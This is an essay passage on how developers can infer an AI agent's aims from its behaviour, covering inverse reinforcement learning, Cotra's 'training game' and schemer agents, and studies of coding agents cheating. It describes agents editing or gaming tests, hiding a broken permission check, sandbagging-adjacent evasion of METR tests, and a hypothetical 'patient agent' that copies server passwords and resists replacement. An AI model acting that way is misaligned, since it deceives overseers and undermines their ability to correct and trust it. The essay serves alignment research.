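Block asks us to consider every conversation that two people could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because there are finitely many words. A large team of programmers picks out all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what his Aunt Bertha would say, and stores them in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and prints its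 fourth, and so on.

The machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge says, and would have done so had he said anything else. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence of his own ability. Block also argues that the same trick would work for a whole robot, because its senses could deliver only a finite number of different inputs in a given time.

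Block can still accept that the Martians are intelligent. His argument requires only that one kind of inner process is not intelligence, and many other kinds could be.

His argument about intelligence can be extended to intention. Suppose a table lists, for every message the developer could send and every state her files could be in, what the correctness agent would do next. A machine that followed the table would fix the leap-year rule, report her faulty test and keep working if someone rigged the test file. It would correctly answer all the questions based on Bratman's three roles. But an intention is supposed to give the agent problems to reason about, and this machine does no reasoning. Whoever filled in the table had already solved those problems, so if anyone intended the program to be correct, that person did.

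A natural reply is that nobody could build such a table. Suppose the judge makes only thirty remarks in the hour and chooses each from a thousand possible sentences. The machine would need replies for 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different sequences of remarks, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A machine with the right dispositions over that range of conversations would have to work out its replies in some way that needs less storage, and that might be all we mean by thinking.

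This reply is less damaging than it looks, because Block is discussing what intelligence *is*, and a counterexample to a claim of that kind need not be buildable. If a defender of dispositions adds that a system must produce its replies without an enormous table, she is setting a condition on how the system works inside, and Block wanted her to admit that such a condition is needed.

Still, real agents cannot memorise everything, so a wide range of appropriate behaviour is good evidence that an agent has some inner process that generalises. The Othello experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss supports the same conclusion. But the correctness agent and the test agent could both have such a process, so the argument from size helps to rule out the table without helping us decide between the two agents.

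### When two interpretations fit

Ward and colleagues tested their behavioural definition on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. It translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English when they asked, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4, because it changed its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed.

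They offer two readings of what happened. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, C-4, in which case it resembles Louis, who did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, the first translation may have been intentional.

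Both readings fit the two exchanges, but further tests might decide between them. Someone could first ask the model what the French text describes, or mention C-4 without saying that the user already knows how to make it. The two sides disagree only about cases that no possible test could decide.

Block describes cases like this when discussing older arguments against behaviourism, the view that mental states are dispositions to behave. A person might behave as if in pain because she is in pain, or because she has an overwhelming desire to seem so. Hilary Putnam imagined actors so perfect that they would never give themselves away. A coding agent that was a perfect actor would want only to look, in every possible circumstance, like an agent that wants correct programs. It would report the developer's faulty test about 1900 even if it were certain that nobody would find out.

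Dennett would respond that if two interpretations predict an agent's behaviour equally well, there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right. Davidson compared such pairs to temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius, which use different numbers to record the same facts. On this view, it is wrong to say that the perfect actor is only pretending, because pretending requires some situation in which the pretence would stop. Lewis, by contrast, thought that if two quite different interpretations perfectly satisfied every known constraint, this would show that we had not yet found all the constraints.

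Those who think that intention is an inner state say that the actor and the sincere agent differ in what produces their behaviour. The sincere agent reports the faulty test because the program would otherwise be wrong, and the actor reports it to keep up an appearance. But it is hard to say which inner differences count. The Martian example shows that many do not. Block's machine is a convincing example of a system with the wrong kind of processing, but he admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" it lacks, and he gives no general account of the right kind. He was also writing about intelligence, and it would be harder to judge whether such a machine had a particular aim.

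Of the agents that might deceive a developer, the perfect actor is the least worrying, because it would never do anything she did not want. She has more reason to worry about an agent that has behaved well in a few hundred cases but would behave differently in one she has not tried. Accepting the dispositional view does not remove this risk, because on that view the agent's intention depends on everything it would do, including in untested cases. She can accept the view and still examine the agent's internal workings for evidence of how it would behave in those cases, just as an engineer can learn from a bridge's steel what load would make it collapse before any such load crosses it.

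So on either view, the agent's actions can match what the developer intends in every case observed so far without settling what the agent intends. The test about 1 March 1900 may be one of the cases nobody has observed. If the agent's actions would match in every possible case, then it intends the same thing as the developer on the dispositional view, but on the inner-state view it could still be the actor.

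## How far choices can tell one aim from another

A developer cannot observe every case, but she can look for the most informative ones. These are divergence cases, in which two candidate aims would lead to different actions, so the agent's choice is evidence of which aim it has. To find one, she has to know which aims to compare, and those of the correctness agent and the test agent are not the only possibilities.

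### Four aims behind the same good work

An agent that has done everything its developer asked might have any of several intentions. It might intend the outcome she wants, as the correctness agent intends a correct program. It might be a deferential agent, which intends to do what she wants, whatever that is. It might be an approval agent, which intends to get a high rating from her. (The test agent is similar, but its score comes from a file instead of a person.) Or it might be a patient agent, which intends something that will become possible only later, such as taking control of the company's servers. The patient agent does good work now because people give more access to an agent they trust.

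The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* compares training a model to choosing someone to run a business. "Saints" really want to help, "sycophants" follow the letter of the owner's instructions and make the business look successful, and "schemers" want control of the business for their own purposes. The sycophant corresponds to the approval agent and the schemer to the patient agent. But the saint wants both to run the business well and to accomplish what the owner wants, and these aims can diverge.

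Two men might each buy their wives tulips every Friday. The first wants his wife to have tulips, while the second wants his wife to have whatever flowers she likes best and believes those are tulips. The florist could not tell the men apart until both wives stopped liking tulips, when only the first man would keep buying them. Philosophers call the first man's desire *de re* (about the thing) and the second man's *de dicto* (about what is said).

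The correctness agent resembles the first man, and the deferential agent, which fits Christiano's definition of intent alignment, resembles the second. The developer intends the program to be correct. By Searle's test, only the correctness agent's intention has the same content, because the deferential agent's intention is about her wishes. She might still prefer the deferential agent, since it would adapt if she changed her mind and it comes closer to sharing her intention in Bratman's sense.

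Each pair of aims has its own divergence cases. These examples use the date program:

| Aims | Situation | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness or deference | The developer learns that her program must agree with an old spreadsheet that treats 1900 as a leap year | The correctness agent keeps the right answer; the deferential agent changes it |
| Correctness or approval | She is sure that 1900 was a leap year and gives low ratings to anyone who disagrees | The correctness agent gives the right answer; the approval agent gives hers |
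| Deference or approval | The program fails for some dates that she will never check | The deferential agent fixes it; the approval agent doesn't bother |
| Correctness or a later aim | The agent comes across a password for the company's servers | The correctness agent has no use for it; the patient agent copies it |
| Deference or a later aim | She wants to replace the agent with a newer one | The deferential agent helps; the patient agent tries to prevent it |
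| Approval or a later aim | The agent can get a top rating today only by giving up access it could use later | The approval agent takes the rating; the patient agent keeps the access |

In the first case, the developer knows the facts but wants the wrong answer. In the second, she wants a correct program and is only mistaken about the calendar, so the deferential agent would give the right answer too.

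In *Without specific countermeasures*, Ajeya Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a powerful model, Alex, using human ratings on many kinds of task and only the most obvious safety precautions. Cotra argues that training would push Alex towards "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as desirable as possible while knowingly disregarding what the researchers intend whenever that earns more reward. In many of her cases where reward and the researchers' intent diverge, the evaluators are mistaken. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would probably have earned more reward by hiding its knowledge that the Earth goes round the Sun.

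Cotra adds that if Magma removed every such case from training, honest obedience and playing the training game would earn equal rewards, so training would not favour either. Different aims can lead an agent to play the training game. The approval agent would do it for the rating itself, and the patient agent to stay trusted.

The patient agent is the hardest to identify, because it has reason to imitate one of the others whenever it suspects a test. As Cotra notes, if researchers construct situations in which Alex might misbehave, Alex has an incentive to work out how likely it is to be in one. A divergence case therefore works only if the patient agent believes it is real. Even then, the agent could have any of many later aims, and its good behaviour in the meantime would not show which.

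### From choices to rewards

Machine learning researchers study a mathematical version of this problem, in which a reward function represents the agent's aim by giving a number to each outcome or action. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible under a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from behaviour. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), engineers have used the inverse method to learn from expert drivers and guide self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings.

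The standard model of the agent's situation has a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 one step from now is worth 9. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more discounted reward on average.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the reward functions that would make an observed policy optimal, and noted that there are a great many. One of them gives every outcome a reward of zero, which makes any behavior optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This method selects one reward, but it doesn't show that the agent has that reward.

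The zero reward represents an agent with no aims. Amin and Singh (2016) show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no series of experiments can rule it out, because an agent with no aims may behave in any way at all, including exactly like an agent that has an aim.

However, a zero reward is compatible with the correctness agent's behaviour but gives no reason to expect it. An indifferent agent that tossed a coin between two options in each task would do what the developer wanted in all twenty tasks only about once in a million attempts. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that the zero reward does not fit every kind of agent. A maximum-entropy agent favours better actions but keeps its choices as random as its reward allows. With a zero reward it would choose completely at random, so any consistent preference would rule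 that reward out. In any case, an agent with a zero reward has no aim that could compete with the developer's.

### When two rewards describe one aim

Another ambiguity comes from a technique for speeding up training. Engineers sometimes give an agent extra rewards for making progress, but badly chosen extras can teach it the wrong behaviour. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add rewards without changing which policies are optimal. They give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from *s* to a new state *s*′, they replace its reward *R* with

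*R*′ = *R* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The agent in effect gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole sequence of moves, the extra rewards cancel out except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does.

Suppose an agent has a draft of the date program. It can hand in the draft unchecked for a reward of 5, or check it first and then hand it in for a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, checking first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent checks. Now give the draft a potential of 2, the checked program a potential of 10 and the finished job a potential of 0:

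| Step | *R* | *R*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Hand in the unchecked draft | 5 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |
| Check the draft | 0 | 0 + 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Hand in the checked program | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

Under *R*′, handing in the draft is worth 3 and checking first is worth 7, so the agent still prefers to check by the same margin of 4. Yet *R* seems to describe an agent that cares about delivering a good program, and *R*′ one that cares about checking and gets nothing from delivery.

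To test whether these aims differ, suppose the agent learns that if it starts checking, it will never be able to hand anything in. Under *R*, checking is now worth 0, so the agent hands in the draft for 5. Under *R*′, the agent gets 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 for every step it is stuck with a checked program. With discounting, these losses total 9, so checking is worth 7 − 9 = −2, and the agent again hands in the draft, for 3. An agent that enjoyed checking for its own sake would get 7 for it and lose nothing by being stuck, so it would check.

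*R* and *R*′ therefore describe the same aim. They are like two ways of paying a builder, either on completion or in advance with a refund if the job isn't finished. The agent that enjoys checking has a different aim, even though its rewards match *R*′ at every step in the original situation. Its rewards differ from *R*′ only for getting stuck, which didn't happen in that situation.

Recent work finds the same ambiguities in general. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in a fixed environment, the behaviour of a maximum-entropy agent determines its reward only up to shaping and changes to the rewards for events that never occur. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that fits such an agent. If the agent chooses action *a* in state *s* with probability π(*a*|*s*), we can assign the states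 any values ν we like, and the behaviour will be optimal for the reward

*r*(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a*|*s*) + ν(*s*) − γ × (the average ν of the next state).

According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data from the same environment removes the ambiguity due to shaping. That ambiguity is harmless to a developer. She should worry instead about the rewards for events that never occur, which she will not learn about by watching the agent do more of the same work.

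### Aims and ways of pursuing them

These results assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least that it falls short of the best choices in a known way. Ward and colleagues' theorem also assumes an optimal agent. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens without such an assumption. The paper is about machines that learn people's preferences by watching them, but its mathematics also applies to a developer watching a machine.

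They describe an agent using a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, and has to work out the planner and the reward. Suppose the agent finds the developer's faulty test about 1900 and can either report it or make the program give the wrong answer. It reports the test. Here are three explanations:

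| Planner | Reward for reporting | Reward for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Reports the test whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

An agent that gives the right answer may want to do so and pick the action with the highest reward. It may also prefer the wrong answer but always act against its own aim by picking the action with the lowest reward. Or it may ignore rewards, in which case its choices fit any rewards equally well. Without assumptions about how the agent turns rewards into choices, an observer therefore learns nothing about its rewards. Testing the agent in more environments may not help, because all three explanations can predict the same choices there.

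A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Take any planner and reward that fit the agent's behaviour. A short program can apply the planner to the reward to get the policy. Another short program can turn that policy into any of the explanations in the table, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy chooses. None of these explanations can therefore be much more complex than the true one. Reversing the true explanation only takes two minus signs, so it is about as simple to say that the agent wants incorrect programs and always fails to write them. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one that abbreviates her favourite explanation to a single character.)

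Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find most reasonable is *more* complex than those in the table. Human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture may not hold for a machine that makes fewer or simpler mistakes, but even then, simplicity could give the reasonable explanation little advantage over the others.

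An intention, at least in Bratman's sense, guides conduct towards what the agent intends, so the strange explanations in the table do not describe rival intentions. In one, the agent's aim always leads it away from what it aims at, and in the other, the planner ignores the reward, so the reward does not guide anything. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that when people judge each other's preferences, they rely on shared "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption, and a developer who accepts it can reject both explanations.

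Charity is less helpful when the agent could have made a mistake. Suppose the agent makes the program give the wrong answer about 1900. It may want the test to pass, or it may want a correct program but believe that every fourth year is a leap year. It is not obviously more charitable to call the agent cunning than ignorant. The developer could delete the faulty test and see what the agent does. If the agent is mistaken about leap years, it would still give the wrong answer, whereas if it wanted the test to pass, it would no longer have a reason to. But she would have to assume that the agent's beliefs about leap years don't depend on the contents of the test file, which is an assumption about its planner.

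### What varied environments can reveal

If an agent reliably chooses what is best by its own standards, an observer can learn a great deal about its aims by varying its environment. Amin and Singh set aside "representational" ambiguities, which make no difference to behaviour in any environment. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so they don't represent different intentions.

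An ambiguity is "experimental" if the experiments so far cannot distinguish two rewards but another experiment could. Amin and Singh's example is an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a location *x*. It might care only about *x*, or it might also care a little about another location *y* on one of the shortest paths. Moving the walls can reveal that it also values *y*, and that it prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is no more than 4 steps away.

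Amin and Singh then suppose that the observer can choose where every action leads. She first offers the agent choices between many pairs of states at a time, which halves the number of candidates for its favourite state in each experiment. She finds its least favourite in the same way. Then, for each remaining state, she offers a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the favourite and the least favourite. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of the favourite, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. She can adjust all the gambles together, halving her uncertainty with each experiment. With 1,024 states, she would need 27 experiments: ten to find the favourite, ten to find the least favourite and seven to place the rest to within 0.01.

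Amin and Singh call this observer "omnipotent" and admit that such control is unrealistic. In their simulation, she could only add and remove walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the others had none. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5. They prove that if the observer always picks the next maze that is guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining candidate rewards, she needs only modestly more mazes than the best possible strategy would.

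Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer can recover a maximum-entropy agent's reward up to a constant if she sees the agent act in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses several tasks to learn rewards that generalise to new ones, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) explains in general terms why combining tasks reduces ambiguity. A developer may not need to know the reward exactly. The 2026 survey reports a proof that if the environments differ enough (technically, if their transition matrices are linearly independent), the inferred reward will carry over to new environments without being fully identified.

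The choice of environments can matter as much as how many there are. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids that have the same kinds of squares in different layouts. Teaching a learner in the first grid leaves an ambiguity that can make it fail in the second, while teaching it in the second produces a reward that works in both. The two layouts allow different comparisons between outcomes. Similarly, a developer can learn more about an agent's aim from one job with a faulty test than from a thousand jobs with sound tests.

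All of these theorems assume a given list of states or features. If the list includes whether the program is correct but not whether the developer still wants it to be correct, the correctness agent and the deferential agent have the same reward function, and no rearrangement of the listed states would separate them. The spreadsheet case separates them only because it treats what the developer wants as something that can change.

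The patient agent raises a further problem because it cares about what happens after the experiment. Its behaviour depends on how it expects the developer to respond, so its situation resembles a game between two players. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers games in which one player makes the best response to the other's policy. If both policies stay fixed, the responses may not determine the responding player's reward. The paper's goal is therefore only to find a reward that would produce approximately the same responses, and in some cases even that cannot be done with the desired accuracy. Such a reward might be enough for a developer who wanted only to predict her agent. But a reward that predicts how the patient agent behaves under her usual checks might not predict what it would do without them.

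### How many matching tasks are enough?

If the developer can't design a divergence case, she may still come across one by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that her agent must be either the correctness agent or the test agent, and that the two would act differently in 1% of tasks because those tasks have a faulty test. If she chooses tasks at random, the probability that *n* tasks include no divergence case is 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at 299 tasks, which gives her a 95% chance of meeting at least one.

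Now suppose she has tried 200 tasks and the agent did what she wanted in every one. The correctness agent was certain to produce this record. The test agent would have produced it with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134, because it would have had to meet no faulty tests. If she began by thinking the two agents equally likely, the probability that she has the correctness agent is now

1 / (1 + 0.134) ≈ 88%.

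The answer depends on her starting odds. If she had given the correctness agent only a 10% chance at first, the same record would raise it to about 45%. Higher starting odds would make sense if honesty or obedience were an especially simple or natural strategy for training to find, but Cotra does not find the arguments for this compelling. The number of possible aims doesn't fix their probabilities, because training doesn't pick an aim at random. So the starting odds needn't be lower just because a patient agent could have countless later aims and a helpful agent only a few.

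If the two aims led to different choices in only 0.1% of tasks, the developer would need 2,995 tasks for a 95% chance of meeting such a case. Testing is also harder if the agent can recognise tests. If a patient agent would diverge in 1% of tasks, but recognises half of those as tests and behaves well in them, she would need 598 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave. After 200 matching tasks, the probability that the agent shares her aim, rather than being the patient agent, would rise from 50% to only 73%.

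One failure would not be conclusive either, because agents make mistakes. Suppose the two agents are equally likely at first, and the correctness agent overlooks one faulty test in ten. A program that gave the wrong answer to satisfy a faulty test would raise the probability that the test agent wrote it from 50% to about 91%.

All of these calculations assume that the two aims lead to different choices on at least some of the test tasks. If every test file is sound, the correctness agent and the test agent will both produce a perfect record, so odds that start even will stay even however many tasks the developer runs. She would learn more by putting a deliberate mistake in one test file. To catch the patient agent, she would also have to keep it from suspecting that she was testing it.

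## What behavioural tests of AI systems have found

A deliberate mistake in a test file creates a divergence case, in which different intentions would lead to different actions. Researchers have run thousands of tests like this on AI systems. Some experiments change the situation after training to see which of two aims a system continues to serve. Others train copies of a model on identical outputs and check whether the copies later behave alike.

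### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, so the reward matched what the researchers wanted. But an agent that had learned to seek the coin would have played these levels in the same way as one that had learned only to go right.

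The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

Counting the coins collected would have been misleading, because an agent heading right often runs into one. In a later experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. *CoinRun* suggests that the standard agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The standard agent didn't seek out the coin and would continue past it.

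This agent had trained on 100,000 different levels, but the variety didn't help because the coin was in the same place in every level. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in a repeat of the experiment, spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere. The altered levels added divergence cases to the training. Going right no longer always earned the reward, so training began to favour going for the coin.

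A little variety in training does not always teach an agent the intended goal. In a similar game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze, first with the cheese in the upper right corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, the mouse still learned to head for the corner. It stopped relying on the location only when the region was quite large.

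Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agents were not pursuing it, but they might have been heading for the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. Agents reached it 114 times, and each time they went through and kept moving right.

In another of their games, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Like the test agent, they seemed to treat something the designers regarded as a means as their goal.

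These agents were small networks that played from the pixels on a screen, and there is little basis for attributing plans or commitments to them. Still, the experiments show that even when training rewards exactly what the designers want, they may not be able to infer an agent's goal from its success.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave language models something like the developer's faulty test on a large scale. They took coding tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic problems, and SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects. They had a language model alter the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. The agents were told to put the specification first and leave the tests alone, so the researchers counted any pass as cheating.

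The researchers altered the tests in two ways. In the "one-off" version, a single expected answer is wrong. For example, a test might require *f*(2) to be 5 when the specification makes it 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require *f*(2) to be both 4 and 5. An agent that wanted to do what the developer wanted might take a single odd answer as intentional, like the old spreadsheet's treatment of 1900 as a leap year. It could not explain the conflicting version this way, because no ordinary function returns two different values for the same input.

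For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues checked that both the known correct repair and the unrepaired program failed the altered tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

The newest results come from Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, who ran five of Anthropic's Claude models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks:

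| Model | Cheating rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | Zhong and colleagues |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 49% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 28–30% | Liang and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18% | Liang and colleagues |

The two studies allowed agents different numbers of steps, so the drop between them is only a rough guide to progress.

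The instructions greatly affected how often agents cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the loosest prompt told agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which no program could do without cheating. The next prompt left out the requirement to pass the tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with either prompt. The strictest prompt told them to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to shape the code to pass it. With this prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

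An agent that intended the tests to pass, whatever the developer wanted, would have no reason to respond to the prompt like this. GPT-5 responded more like the deferential agent, or like an approval agent working out what will earn a good rating. But with similarly strict instructions on SWE-bench, GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the conflicting tasks. None of these three aims explains both results by itself, which supports Goldstein and Levinstein's worry that a model may have no single stable goal.

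Some of the cheating also seems to happen because agents have no acceptable way to give up. Normally, agents had to keep submitting solutions after a failure. When Zhong and colleagues let them end the task by asking for human intervention, cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

Some ways of cheating are compatible with trying to write a correct program, so a cheating rate doesn't measure how many agents aim to pass the tests instead. Claude models cheated on these tasks mostly by editing the tests. An agent that deletes the false line from a contradictory test has disobeyed an instruction, but its program may still be correct. Other methods are harder to reconcile with the aim of writing a correct program. GPT-5 once created a value that counted as equal to any text, so it would match two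 different expected answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made a program count how often a test had called it and give a different answer the second time.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for passes that agents hadn't earned and found that their share varied widely, even between models from the same company. On tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, it classed 73% of the passes it compared for Claude Fable 5 as violations, and 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the rate was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% (of 96 passes) for GPT-6 Astra.

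### Poor skill, confusion or a different aim

An agent may do the wrong thing in a divergence case because it lacks the skill to do what the developer wants or has misunderstood her, not because it has a different aim.

Langosco and colleagues check whether an agent that fails is still competent. An agent that gets stuck or dies has failed for lack of ability, but one that crosses a difficult level and ignores the coin has not. To make this distinction precise, they compare an explanation that treats the agent as pursuing some goal with one that treats it as a device following fixed rules. They say that goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable under the first explanation.

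In the coding experiments, Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks than on those of harder ones. This suggests that agents don't cheat only when they can't write the program, since they would then cheat most on the hardest tasks. It doesn't completely rule out a lack of skill, because, as the researchers point out, even a shortcut may require an agent to understand a complicated project first.

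In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a program use the setting "database" instead of its outdated equivalent, "db". But the test had been altered to require that "db" take precedence when both were present. The model wrote that it should preserve "backward compatibility" (keeping old settings working), and it made the program satisfy the test. A second model, which was checking for cheating, accepted this explanation. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether Opus 4.1 had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

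*ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch. In one experiment, the models had internet access but were told not to cheat. A panel of nine language-model judges flagged cheating on 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the original source code. The models may have misjudged what counted as cheating, but because the prohibition was explicit, they are unlikely to have misjudged whether the developers objected to it.

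Liang and colleagues show how confusion could arise from ordinary work. They gave agents a series of small jobs in which the program was correct and its test was out of date, so the right fix was to update the test. The agents kept notes, including that the program is frozen and that "when a test disagrees, update the test". The researchers then gave these notes to the same models in new sessions, on tasks where the advice was wrong.

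Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 29% to 74% after ten of these jobs. The notes raised the rate by 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6, while Fable 5's rate rose only from 18% to 19%.

The researchers also wrote 50 cases in which a safeguard was broken but its test was correct. In one, a permission check gave an unknown user administrator rights. The right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. Without notes, the five models never hid this defect in 15 attempts. With notes, they hid it in 33 of 60, and in 30 of those the new test required that an unknown user be able to delete things.

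The most natural explanation for these failures is that the agents applied a lesson from earlier jobs too broadly. Sonnet 5 hid the defects in 82.3% of attempts when it had its own notes, but in only 0.8% when it had the full record of its earlier jobs instead. The record showed which jobs the lesson came from, while a note could turn it into a general rule. A lack of skill alone cannot explain the failures, because the notes did not change the models' underlying abilities. The models also don't seem to have had a fixed aim of passing tests, because they behaved much better without the notes.

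By Christiano's definition, an agent that follows such a rule because it believes the developer wants it to is still intent-aligned, like an assistant who buys apples because he wrongly believes his employer prefers them to oranges. But the experiment can't show that the agents had this motive, because an agent that preferred the easiest way to make the test pass could also use the note as a reason. In either case, a developer who tests an agent once with a planted mistake learns only how it behaves at that point, and it may behave differently after ten honest repairs.

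Training can have a similar effect even when a model has learned a rule against cheating. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded "reward hacking", or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Its hacking rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Before the coding training, they had trained other copies to follow a list of rules, including never to game an evaluation. Those copies also learned to hack the coding tasks, but still hacked less than the original model on simple writing tasks. So the coding training had not erased the rule, and ignorance of it does not explain the hacking well.

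### Scoring a model that cheats

Frequent cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate the model's "time horizon". This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. According to *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, from the news site Transformer, METR used over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

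METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

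The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

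Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't infer an agent's aims without assuming something about its abilities. METR had the reverse problem of inferring a model's abilities without being sure of its aims. Failing a task shows that a model can't do it only if the model was trying to, and GPT-5.6 Sol was sometimes trying to do something else. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate is not a fixed property of the model.

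### The same code, requested and unrequested

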